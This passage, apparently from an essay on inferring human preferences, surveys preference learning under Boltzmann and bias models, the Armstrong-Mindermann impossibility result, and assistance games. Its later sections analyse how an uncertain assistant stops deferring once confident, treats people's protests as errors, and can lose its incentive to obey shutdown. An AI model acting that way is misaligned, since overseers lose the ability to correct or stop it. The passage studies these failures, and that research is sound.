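Comparisons of short clips, the kind of data that reward models use, do better here. We could ask Ana to compare a clip of arriving dry with one of arriving soaked, a comparison she never makes when choosing how to travel. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind would determine the reward for every step possible in the training environment, if the person's errors follow the Boltzmann formula.

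Oddly, people's errors make it easier to learn how strong their preferences are. If someone never erred, we could learn only that they prefer cycling dry to taking the bus, and taking the bus to cycling soaked. That ranking isn't enough to decide whether to cycle when there is an even chance of rain, because the decision depends on the size of the gaps between the options. If the errors are Boltzmann, we can infer the size of each gap from the error rate. This inference relies heavily on the errors having exactly the assumed form, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational.

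Beliefs can be ambiguous in the same way. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends this line of work from an agent's rewards to its model of the world. It examines which actions an AI might take in a new setting when observers are unsure what that model is.

### Imitating a person who is still learning

The results so far assume that the person already knows what is good for them, or at least errs in a fixed way. But people often discover what they like by trying things. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several genres of film before finding that they enjoy thrillers most. After every film, a predictor has to estimate the person's reward function from what they have watched, without seeing how much they enjoyed it.

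One of their models of the person is a *no-regret learner*, someone whose average regret per step shrinks towards zero over time. Regret here is how much worse the person does than if they had always made the best choice. Such a person may choose badly at first, but their average loss per step eventually becomes very small.

A very crude predictor does well with no-regret learners. It gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person did last and 0 to everything else. Suppose a viewer gets 1 from a thriller, 0.4 from a comedy and 0 from a musical. Over ten evenings, the viewer watches a musical, a comedy, a thriller, another musical and then six thrillers, for a total regret of 1 + 0.6 + 0 + 1 = 2.6. Each evening, the predictor rates highest the genre the viewer watched the evening before. If it starts with comedy, following its top-rated genres would give a total regret of 0.6 + 1 + 0.6 + 0 + 1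 = 3.2. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, with rewards between 0 and 1, this total can never exceed the bound on the learner's regret by more than 1. When there are several situations to choose in, the predictor copies the last action in each, and the extra regret is at most the number of situations.

No method is guaranteed to recover the reward values of a no-regret learner. The proof uses the case of someone who always makes the same choice. Suppose a viewer can choose between two genres and watches only thrillers. The viewer's rewards might be 1 for thrillers and 0 for the other genre, or ½ for each. The viewer has no regret in either case, and the record of choices is the same. The two reward functions are about 0.71 apart (the square root of ½² + ½²), so any estimate must be at least 0.35 away from one of them, however many choices the predictor observes.

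Successful imitation therefore doesn't require much knowledge of what a person wants. The predictor in the ten-evening example correctly recommends thrillers. But if the service loses its licence to show thrillers, the predictor can't choose between comedies and musicals, because it gives both a reward of 0, even though the viewer likes comedies a good deal more. A designer who tested only whether the predictor's first choice pleased the viewer would not have noticed the problem.

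The second model does let the predictor learn reward values. The person makes Boltzmann errors while relying on reward estimates that improve over time. The predictor counts how often the person has chosen each option and inverts the Boltzmann formula. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that if the person learns fast enough, the predictor's average error approaches zero, although the guarantee weakens when some option is very rare. For example, a Boltzmann viewer keeps watching an occasional comedy and, more rarely, a musical, so the predictor can use the ratio of comedies to musicals to infer how much better comedies are.

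The two results differ only because of the assumption about errors, which is a strong one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that Boltzmann rationality does not capture the limits of human reasoning, since a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would need to estimate every reward perfectly.

### When the decision rule is unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that, without an assumption about errors, an observer who already knew what a person would do in every possible situation could conclude nothing about the person's reward function. Any reward function fits any policy π under some decision rule, because the rule can simply be "follow π, whatever the rewards are". They regard this as an instance of Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

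Not knowing which reward function is correct can lead to large losses. Suppose a machine has to choose one of two dishes for Ana, and her reward for each could be anything from −1 to 1. If it picks the soup, her rewards might be −1 for the soup and 1 for the stew. Its regret, the reward she missed, would then be 2, the maximum possible. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected regret to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that no policy can guarantee less than half the maximum regret when every reward function remains possible. This worst case need not be likely, but without some assumption about decision rules, the observer has no basis for calling it unlikely.

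### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and a common response is Occam's razor, which recommends the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of something. They then construct three *degenerate solutions*, which fit a policy π only by restating it:

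- The person has no wants and follows π regardless. Every reward is 0.
- The person always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward is 1 for whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else.
- The person always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The reward is −1 for whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else.

All three are nearly as simple as any solution can be:

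1. Any pair of reward function and decision rule that fits the person includes a recipe for their behaviour, since we can apply the rule to the rewards. No such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
2. Each degenerate pair consists of the shortest program for the behaviour and a few extra lines.
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest pair that fits.

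Suppose the shortest program for everything Ana would ever do had a million lines. A degenerate pair might then have a million and ten, and no pair that fits her behaviour could have many fewer than a million.

Simplicity also can't distinguish a reward function from its exact opposite. For any decision rule *p*, define −*p* as the rule that does with each reward function what *p* would do with its negative. Then

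(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

The reversed pair describes a person who seeks what they like as someone who seeks what they hate. It produces the same behaviour and takes only two extra minus signs to write down.

Opposite wants can explain the same behaviour without such a perverse decision rule. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and infer from the cards that he probably has the weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and infer from his confidence that he has the stronger one. Her rewards in the two cases are exact opposites, and in both she acts sensibly given what she believes. Reading the algorithm in her head might show which explanation is right, but only to someone who already knew which parts of it represented the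 cards and which represented Bob's manner.

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language where the right pair is written "0" and every other pair takes millions of lines, and Occam's razor would succeed there. The results about simplicity hold only for languages that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as finding the action with the largest reward or reversing a sign. Ordinary programming languages appear to meet this condition, though what makes a language reasonable in general is still an open problem. The theorem that any reward function fits any policy doesn't depend on the language.

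Occam's razor would reject the right pair, the one that agrees with human judgements about what the person wants and where they go wrong, only if that pair were more complex than the degenerate ones. Neither result shows that it is, and Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture it. They argue that the right pair must record the size of every bias. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of these people would have to include such details. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures and individuals, and even within one person depending on the wording or order of the questions. After centuries of trying, nobody has found a simple way to infer what people want from their behaviour.

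These arguments show that the right pair is complicated, but not that it needs a longer program than human behaviour does, since that behaviour is complicated too. If people really do act by applying something like a decision rule to something like a reward function, the shortest program for their behaviour may do the same. The right pair would then be the simplest, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they would have to contain it.

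A defender of the conjecture can answer that the right pair also determines how much the person loses by each mistake, which the behaviour alone doesn't. The right pair must then contain extra information, unless there is a short way to calculate those losses from the behaviour. This argument seems plausible to me but incomplete, since nobody has shown that no short method exists.

Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity gives no reason to prefer the right pair to its reversed version, because code that minimises reward is as short as code that maximises it.

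The argument may also seem to prove too much, since simplicity seems to be a good guide in physics even though a physicist could describe the universe with no initial conditions and a single law that lists everything that ever happens. The cases differ because physicists can set up new starting conditions and see which laws predict the result. No new situation could distinguish the competing pairs, because a policy already covers what the person would do in every situation and the pairs agree about all of it.

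Other measures of simplicity seem to have the same problem. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, and sketch a proof that the person with no wants is still among the simplest. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone, or of the decision rule alone, doesn't help, because each degenerate pair has one very simple half. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but someone could get around this by using one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) still accepts the general conclusion that many pairs typically explain the same behaviour and that a bias towards simplicity isn't enough to recover the true preferences.

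### Cake every evening

Suppose Ben can have cake or salad every evening and always has cake. Four explanations fit this behaviour, and the first three are the degenerate pairs. Regret here is the reward Ben could have had that evening minus the reward he got.

| Explanation | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | Decision rule | Regret per evening | What an assistant should serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
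| A maximiser who likes cake | 1 | 0 | Take the highest reward | 0 | Cake |
| A creature of habit with no wants | 0 | 0 | Eat cake regardless | 0 | Either |
| A minimiser who dislikes cake | −1 | 0 | Take the lowest reward | 1 | Salad |
| An impulsive person who would rather have salad | 1 | 3 | Take whatever is most tempting | 2 | Salad |

(Armstrong and Mindermann give the minimiser's regret as −1, but their own formula, the best value minus the actual value, makes it 1.)

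All four explanations predict cake tomorrow, and a salad tomorrow would count against all four. So they have explanatory content, but only about what Ben will do, and it doesn't help separate what he wants from how he decides. The maximiser explanation may be right, since plenty of people like cake, but the same method would also conclude that Ben likes tripping on the stairs.

Observing more of Ben's choices need not settle which explanation is right. Suppose he orders salad when he chooses his dinner in the morning. We would expect this of an impulsive person whom cake tempts only when it is in front of him, but an observer can extend the other explanations to cover it. The maximiser likes ordering salad in the morning and eating cake in the evening, the creature of habit has two habits, and the minimiser dislikes both of the things he does. Because the reward function may depend on the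 situation, it can absorb the new evidence just as redescribed options did.

An assistant could hedge by giving each explanation a probability. If all four are equally likely, cake has an expected reward of (1 + 0 − 1 + 1)/4 = 0.25 and salad (0 + 0 + 0 + 3)/4 = 0.75, so the assistant should serve salad. If the maximiser has a probability of 70 per cent and the others 10 per cent each, the expected reward is 0.7 for cake and 0.3 for salad, so it should serve cake. Watching Ben eat cake for another thousand evenings would not change these probabilities, because all four explanations predict with certainty that he will eat it.

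Rescaling can also change what the assistant should do here. Multiplying the maximiser's rewards by 10 doesn't change how a maximiser behaves. But with four equally likely explanations, it raises the expected reward of cake to 2.5, so the assistant should then serve cake after all.

Most people who knew Ben would still form an opinion about whether he wanted the cake, and they would often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*. A machine would need some too before it could tell Ben's tastes from his lapses.

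## Assumptions that let an AI separate wants from mistakes

Most defenders of preference learning accept that observation alone can't separate Ben's tastes from his mistakes, but they reply that designers can add assumptions about how people make mistakes. Each assumption rules out some explanations of a person's behaviour, and the remaining explanations make predictions that could turn out to be false.

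Boltzmann rationality is one such assumption, but it treats errors as random, and many errors consistently favor one option. Suppose Ben would rather eat salad but gives in to cake on 80 evenings out of 100. With β = 1, the Boltzmann formula gives cake a utility 1.39 higher than salad. Lowering β to 0.5, which assumes that Ben is less reliable, only doubles the gap. At any positive β, the option he picks more often gets the higher utility. To conclude that he prefers salad, an AI needs an assumption about which option his errors favor.

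### Writing temptation into the model

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) allows for two kinds of systematic error, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. A person who discounts hyperbolically values a reward *d* steps away at 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, where *k* measures impatience. With *k* = 1 and steps of a day, such a person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but on day 30 takes the $100 instead of waiting another day for the $110.

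In one example, a woman takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. Another branch was closer to where she started. She walked farther than she needed to if she had wanted a doughnut all along, and if she wanted to eat at the café, she never got there. Hyperbolic discounting can explain this. Suppose the discount rate *k* is 1, a doughnut is worth 5 to her and a meal at the café 11, and she starts 4 steps from the closer doughnut shop and 8 from the café.

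- At the start, the doughnut counts for 5/5 = 1 and the café for 11/9 = 1.22, so she heads for the café.
- When she is one step from the second doughnut shop and 4 from the café, the doughnut counts for 5/2 = 2.5 and the café for 11/5 = 2.2, so she goes in.

An observer can work backwards from her walk to her utilities. If a doughnut is worth 5, the café must be worth between 9 and 12.5. If it were worth less, she would have gone straight to the nearer doughnut shop, and if it were worth more, she would have walked on. Evans and colleagues wrote a program that tests many combinations of utilities, beliefs, impatience and random error, and gives each a probability according to how well it predicts the walk.

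They then gave the program three walks, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at the café. It estimated a 59 per cent probability that the walker preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting concluded the walker preferred doughnuts and had to treat the trip to the café as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54 per cent thought the walker preferred the café, but the margin of error was 7 points, so opinion could have been evenly split. The clearer result came from 120 people who had already seen evidence that the walker liked the café. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation of an odd route.

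This model has explanatory content because it assigns rewards to restaurants and not to occasions. It predicts that the woman would choose the café if she had to order a week ahead, when the delays to both meals are nearly equal. If she ordered doughnuts a week ahead too, that would be evidence against the temptation explanation. An observer of Ben's dinners could avoid being proved wrong by a similar test by assuming that he likes ordering salad in the morning, but this model doesn't allow such tastes.

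Errors can be useful to an observer who understands them. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole no matter how much two possible rewards are worth, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards from that person's behaviour. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and goes for the larger reward, so the observer learns which one is larger.

The approach is limited because designers can include only the errors they know about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a list of biases depends on the current state of psychology, and that omitting an important one would lead to wrong inferences.

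### Learning the errors from examples

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid such lists by training a neural network to play the part of the decision rule. The network takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Because any reward function fits any behaviour under some decision rule, they needed assumptions here too. They supposed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations, and added one of two further assumptions:

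- The observer knows what the person wants in some tasks. The network learns the person's decision rule from those tasks, and the observer then uses it to infer rewards in the others.
- The person is close to rational. The network first learns to imitate a perfect planner, and the training algorithm then adjusts both network and rewards to fit the person's behaviour.

Shah and colleagues tested both versions on simulated people walking through mazes in which seven squares were pleasant or unpleasant. Some were rational and others were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Each type came with and without Boltzmann errors, making twelve in all. They measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards. They also checked how well each method predicted the simulated people's moves in mazes with the same rewards but different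 walls.

| What the observer assumes | Reward collected, average over all 12 types | Reward collected, rational person | Moves predicted, rational person |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are perfectly rational | 67% | 87% | 61% |
| People are Boltzmann-rational | 80% | 74% | 60% |
| Rewards are known in some tasks | 90% | 87% | 62% |
| People are close to rational | 86% | 89% | 64% |
| Only that people plan alike in similar mazes | 3% | 3% | 72% |

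The last row describes a method that learned the decision rule and the rewards together from scratch. It predicted moves better than any other method, yet its rewards were almost useless as a goal. Training had found rewards and a network that worked well together, but the rewards didn't work with any other planner. So although predicting new choices well is good evidence that a model has explanatory content, it is no evidence that the model has identified what people want. Identifying what people want depended on the extra assumptions.

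Shah and colleagues considered their findings mixed because neural networks plan imprecisely. An exact planner that assumed the person was rational recovered rewards worth 98 per cent of the maximum when that assumption was true, clearly more than any network did, but only 9 per cent when the person made Boltzmann errors. They concluded that learners need a middle ground between flexible networks and known biases.

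To apply the first added assumption to real people, researchers need tasks whose goal everyone knows, such as a game with a cash prize. They must also assume that people make the same errors outside the game as in it. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. Researchers could check it by learning a decision rule from one game and using it to infer the players' goal in another.

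### Errors as the cost of thinking

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want a principle that generates plausible human errors, so that designers don't have to list them or learn them from scratch. They recommend resource rationality, the idea that people use limited time and mental effort about as well as they can. For example, habits save the effort of planning, and judging a risk by the few cases that come to mind saves the effort of considering a larger sample.

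Suppose Ana signs the first phone contract she sees, although an hour of comparing offers would have saved her €15 on average. An observer who assumes that thinking takes no time or effort will infer that she likes something about the more expensive contract. But if an hour of her time is worth €20, her choice was sensible and isn't evidence that she does. If this explanation is right, she should compare offers when the likely saving is €200, and she should choose better when she has a free afternoon. If she does neither, her mistake had some other cause. The observer has to measure the time and effort separately, say by timing her, because otherwise they could explain any choice by assuming that thinking takes enough effort.

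Designers can build this idea into a learning system by giving decision rules a lower starting probability the more computation they need. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write that, unlike a preference for simple explanations, this "may avoid" the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. It seems to count against two of the three degenerate explanations. One is that the person works to find the worst option, which would mean spending effort to become worse off. The other is that the person wants nothing. Any careful planning counts against this explanation, because a person with no wants has nothing to gain from thinking.

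Resource rationality doesn't rule out the third explanation, that a person simply likes whatever they do. It limits only how people choose, not what they may want, so Ben may still enjoy tripping on the stairs. Ruling that out requires a further assumption about which wants are plausible.

Armstrong and Mindermann raise a different doubt, that many biases look sensible only as adaptations to the environment in which humans evolved. To explain these biases as good uses of limited thought, a theorist would have to reconstruct that environment, which is extremely difficult. The theorist would also have to assume that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which Armstrong and Mindermann say is "certainly not the case".

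### Comparisons that separate goals from beliefs

False beliefs are an easier target than weakness of will, because an observer can choose questions in which the beliefs make no difference. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* develops this idea for the short clips that people compare when they train a reward model. It assumes that people score a clip by adding the rewards they see to the value they expect afterwards:

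score = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T)

Here *r* is the person's reward for each step, and V(*s_T*) is what the person expects to follow from the clip's final state. That expectation may be completely wrong.

Suppose two people want a robot to reach a treasure quickly. They score each clip of its movement by taking the points they expect the robot to earn after the clip ends and subtracting 1 for each step shown. Clip A shows one step, ending at the left-hand wall, and clip B shows two steps, ending somewhat nearer the treasure. One person wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure. That person expects 9 points after clip A and 5 after clip B, so A scores 8 and B scores 3. The other person knows about the wall and expects only 2 points after A, so A scores 1 and B still scores 3. The first person therefore chooses A and the second chooses B, although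 they have the same goal. A learner that ignored their expectations might conclude that the first person likes being near the left-hand wall.

If two clips end in the same state, V cancels out, and only the rewards along the way can affect the choice. The learner can also use clips with different endings, as long as it estimates *r* and V separately. In a simulated five-by-five grid, the method recovered the same reward function from two people with beliefs like these, though accurate recovery took about 15,000 comparisons from each. Clips with a shared ending made learning faster.

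To test the assumption on real people, a researcher could teach them a new fact about the environment. If the assumption holds, their choices between clips with the same ending should not change. If the choices do change, people are judging the clips in some other way, and may, for example, be responding to regret, as Knox and colleagues proposed. In that case, the method can mistake people's false beliefs for goals.

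The method also assumes that people see everything relevant in a clip and recognise what they want when it happens. The method would help with Sam, who mistook wasabi for avocado, if the clip ran long enough to show her face when she tasted it. It would not help with Ben, because he isn't mistaken about what cake is.

### Biased raters and biased users

Two studies from 2026 deal with biases that go beyond plain factual error. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, change how much a reward model learns from each comparison. A language model first estimates the probability *D* that the rater's chosen answer reflects a known bias. A formula then gives that comparison its own β:

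β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (θ − D)))

The designer sets *k* and θ. With *k* = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice that looks sound (*D* = 0.1) gets a β of 0.98, and one that looks biased (*D* = 0.9) gets a β of 0.02, so it hardly affects training.

They tested this on questions that often lead people into well-known errors, such as judging that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. In the simulated training data, raters preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Before this training, the language model correctly answered 42 per cent of the questions in the larger of two test sets. Ordinary training on the biased comparisons reduced this to about 2 per cent, while training with adjusted βs raised it to 68 per cent.

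The gain depended on how well the model detected biases. Accuracy improved by over 80 points for types of bias it recognised more than 85 per cent of the time, but hardly changed for those it detected little better than by guessing. Horter and colleagues also used questions with known answers to correct the detector and choose the settings. The method therefore relies on a standard of error from outside the comparisons. That standard is easy to defend for questions about probability, because it comes from mathematics, but there is no similar authority for judging whether Ben's choice of dinner was a mistake.

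Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask whether an observer could discover a bias from behaviour. Suppose Ana enjoys 40 per cent of her visits to a restaurant but remembers half of the bad visits as good. She then remembers 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70 per cent of her visits as good. Biechy and colleagues prove that she will behave exactly like someone with a perfect memory who enjoys 70 per cent of their visits. In their simulations, several methods of classifying users from their choices did no better than chance.

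They get a better result for confirmation bias, where people discount bad experiences more heavily the surer they are that an option is good. If an observer makes the favourite option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user gives it up while a biased one keeps choosing it. In the simulations, 16 failures in a row were enough to tell the two kinds of user apart about 95 per cent of the time. It is not yet known whether an observer could recognise confirmation bias without intervening.

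This test is unsuitable for real users as it stands. Biechy and colleagues say that 16 forced failures would be far too disruptive and that researchers should never fabricate outcomes. The test also distinguishes only the two types of user in the model, whereas a real person might keep returning to a disappointing restaurant out of habit or loyalty.

### Why a wrong model of error is hard to notice

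Paul Christiano, who helped to develop training from human feedback, argued in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015) that modelling error is the main difficulty. In his thought experiment, we know what a person would do after any sequence of observations and have unlimited computing power, but we still don't know how to work out what the person wants. A perfect model of behaviour only lets a machine act as the person would. To do better, the machine has to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, so any improvement on the person's performance depends on its model of error. Making the model of error predict more accurately doesn't solve the problem, as the last row of Shah and colleagues' results illustrates.

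Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans warned in 2017 that inverse reinforcement learning can fail badly when its model of the person is wrong. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who underestimates the work a paper needs, allows two weeks for it, works through the night and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting may conclude that the student enjoys writing all night. A machine acting on this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

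More data can make such a machine more confident without making it more accurate. Ben prefers salad, but after 100 of his evenings, a Boltzmann model estimates the gap in favour of cake at 1.39, with a standard error of 0.25. After 10,000 similar evenings, the standard error falls to 0.025, but the estimate still favours cake.

Defenders can answer that more varied data would expose the mistake. If Ben chooses salad 80 per cent of the time when he orders in the morning, no single pair of utilities fits both his morning and his evening choices at the same β, so the Boltzmann model fails. This is a good reply, and it shows why assumptions that limit a model are useful, but the failure doesn't show how to repair the model. A designer could add temptation in the evening or excessive virtue in the morning. The two repairs may fit Ben's choices equally well, and most people would choose temptation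 because of what they already believe about cake.

### Judgements about mistakes as evidence

Stuart Armstrong proposes using such beliefs openly, as the normative assumptions that a machine needs. One possible assumption is that if a person sincerely regrets a choice, the choice was probably a mistake.

In 2019 Armstrong set out a research agenda for turning one person's preferences into a utility function. It starts from comparisons people make in their heads, as when Ben imagines an evening with cake and one with salad and feels that the salad evening would be better. The central normative assumption is that these comparisons express preferences. The agenda then adds what people think about their own preferences, such as Ben's wish that he cared less about cake, and combines everything into one function. The procedure has to weigh conflicting comparisons against each other, and Armstrong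 aims for an adequate result rather than a uniquely correct one.

This may not escape the original problem. When Ben says "I shouldn't have eaten that", he is performing another action, which a complete policy already includes. Each of the earlier explanations of his behaviour can fit that action, just as it could fit his ordering salad in the morning. If the sentence is treated only as behaviour to be fitted, it therefore doesn't help us choose between them.

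Ben's statement that he regrets eating the cake is evidence about his wants only if the observer assumes that such statements tend to be true. Measurement in general requires assumptions like this. The height of a mercury column, for example, is evidence about temperature only if we assume the two are connected. That assumption is reasonable because different instruments agree, and the assumption about regret can be supported in a similar way. If Ben regrets the cake the next morning, asks his flatmate not to buy any, and orders salad in advance, all three suggest that he wants to avoid cake, and his friends may reach the same conclusion independently. If his regrets bore no relation to anything else he said or did, they would be weak evidence of what he wants.

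So judgements about error are an unusual kind of behaviour, because they are about the thing the observer wants to know. The comparison with thermometers fails in one respect, because physicists can explain temperature without relying on any instrument, but nobody has an account of mistakes that doesn't depend on somebody's judgement. Even Evans and colleagues judged their program against ordinary people's opinions.

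These judgements are also unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate expected utility theory. The participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. For those participants, a machine would have recorded different mistakes before and after the argument. A designer must therefore decide whose judgements to use and when to collect them.

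### How uncertainty makes an assistant ask

If a machine can't be certain which error model is right, it could keep several and act cautiously. This is the idea behind Russell's assistance games. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues analysed a simple case called the off-switch game, in which a robot can act, switch itself off, or let a person decide whether it should act.

Suppose an assistant could book Ana a taxi on a wet evening. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that the ride is worth 10 to her, and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −8 because she is saving for a holiday. Being interrupted with a question is worth −1 to her.

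| What the assistant does | Expected reward for Ana |
|---|---|
| Books the taxi without asking | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−8) = 2.8 |
| Does nothing | 0 |
| Asks, and books only if she agrees | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 = 5 |

The assistant asks because her answer would prevent the loss of 8, not because a rule tells it to defer to her. Likewise, it should let her cancel a taxi it has already booked, because cancelling would be evidence that she doesn't want it. A machine that treated its best estimate of her preferences as certain would book the taxi and have no reason to let her cancel it.

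The calculation assumes that Ana knows what she wants. If she gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time, asking is worth 0.6 × 0.75 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.25 × (−8) − 1 = 2.7, slightly less than booking without asking. Whether the assistant asks therefore depends on its model of her errors, and a designer who underestimates how reliable people are will get an assistant that consults them too little.

Smitha Milli and colleagues showed in 2017 that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that infers their preferences can do better than one that simply obeys. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this also means a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person.

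### When the assistant stops asking

The assistant asks only while an answer might change what it does. If experience raises its confidence that Ana wants the taxi to 99 per cent, booking without asking is worth 9.82 and asking is worth 8.9, so it stops asking. Yudkowsky calls the general problem "fully updated deference". Once an AI has learned everything its model lets it learn from people, it learns nothing new from their objections and has no more reason to defer to them.

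Uncertainty leads an AI to defer to people only if its model connects what they say with what they want. Suppose the assistant gives a 70 per cent probability to Ben's being a maximiser who likes cake and 10 per cent to each of three other explanations. Ben now says that he doesn't want any cake. If every explanation includes a matching account of why he would say so, his words are equally likely under all four, so the probabilities don't change. The assistant serves him cake even though it assigns a 30 per cent chance to being wrong about him.

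If an AI's list of possible rewards leaves out the one that people actually have, the AI may become confident in a false one and treat their protests as mistakes. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) gives small examples in which errors in the programmers' description of the possible rewards remove the AI's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

Defenders reply that an assistant that really knew what Ana wanted would be right to stop asking, as a friend can order for her in a restaurant. They are right, but an assistant that was equally confident and mistaken would make the same calculation and couldn't tell that it was wrong. Defenders can also say that tastes change and new situations arise, so a good assistant never finishes learning. This helps if the designer has allowed for change, because a model with fixed preferences will treat a new taste as noise.

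Russell's safeguard is to give some probability to every logically possible preference, so that the true one is never ruled out. This protects against missing rewards but not against a wrong account of how people err. If the designer also gave some probability to every possible decision rule, Armstrong and Mindermann's result would apply again, and the assistant would learn nothing from anything Ana did. The designer therefore has to exclude some decision rules, and risks excluding the right one.

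Milli and colleagues suggest a more practical remedy. A robot can look for signs that its model is wrong, such as orders that would be improbable under every reward it considers, and lean towards obedience when it finds them. If an assistant's model included rain and fares but not Ana's holiday savings, this check would reveal the problem once the model could no longer account for her refusals. It would miss a false explanation that predicts her behaviour as well as the true one.

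Uncertainty about rewards thus shifts much of the trivialisation worry to the starting assumptions about error. This is still better than treating the best fit as certain, because an assistant with a roughly correct model will ask before doing something that could do serious harm. Designers who don't trust their model that far can give people a veto that works whatever the assistant believes. The veto then provides the protection, and the learned preferences only determine what the assistant proposes.

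## Whether a model of choices can say what is good for people

A veto can stop an assistant from acting on a bad proposal, but it doesn't help the assistant make a good one. To propose something better than what Ana would have done on her own, the assistant needs a measure on which her choice could score badly. Premise (4) of the trivialisation worry is that an objective cannot guide an AI if no choice can count as a mistake under it.

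### Regret that is zero by construction

The usual measure of a mistake is regret. Under the degenerate reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to anything else, the person collects the maximum reward at every step, so their regret is, in Armstrong and Mindermann's words, "identically zero".

The argument doesn't depend on what the person does, so it applies equally to a smoker who has tried ten times to quit and a pensioner who transfers her savings to a caller pretending to be her bank. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) describes American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although the traffic comes from the right. A model with this reward function predicts all these people's behaviour perfectly, but it also implies that they all did as well as they could.

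Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an AI may be manipulating people when it pushes them into situations where they act very badly by their own reward function. If regret is zero everywhere, there are no such situations, so this test can't detect manipulation either, even by the caller who robbed the pensioner.

Any model that assumes people always do what they themselves judge best has the same defect, no matter how much it predicts. A Boltzmann model is only a little better because, as with Ben's cake, it treats the more frequent choice as the preferred one. If the smoker lights up after 95 meals in 100, the model treats not smoking after the other five as the lapse.

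Even so, premise (4) is too strong. A zero-regret objective can guide an AI whose job is to carry out what people would do anyway, such as renewing Ana's bus pass every month. It fails if the AI is supposed to do better than she would or, less obviously, if the AI's own behaviour affects what she chooses.

### From choosing to being better off

Anyone who bases advice on a person's choices infers first that she prefers what she chose, and then that she is better off with what she prefers.

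The first step can fail because of a false belief, as it did with Sam's spoonful of wasabi, but it can also fail for other reasons. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without noticing. Her host may conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, when she is hoping he will move it away. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

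The second step fails whenever people knowingly put something ahead of their own good, as Ana does if, out of what Sen calls commitment, she keeps a promise that leaves her worse off. Hausman therefore denies that satisfying someone's preferences is the same as making them better off, even if the preferences are informed and rational. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) report in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that Hausman still thinks preferences are usually good evidence of well-being, because people mostly choose with their own good in mind and have reasonable beliefs about it.

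Armstrong and Mindermann connect the first step with Hume's point about "is" and "ought". To judge how well a reward function *R* accounts for a policy π, an observer needs

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

where the sum runs over decision rules *p*, and P(*p*) is the probability that the observer gave each rule beforehand. Suppose Ben eats cake every evening, and the observer considers only two rules, "take what you like best" and "take what is most tempting". If Ben likes cake best, both rules lead to cake, so the probability of his behaviour is 1. If he would rather have salad, only the second rule leads to cake. An observer who thought that rule 10 per cent likely will take the cake as strong evidence, ten to one, that Ben likes it best. One who thought it 90 per cent likely will learn almost nothing. In their terms Ben's behaviour is the "is", his reward function is the "ought", and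 P(*p*) is the extra assumption that connects them.

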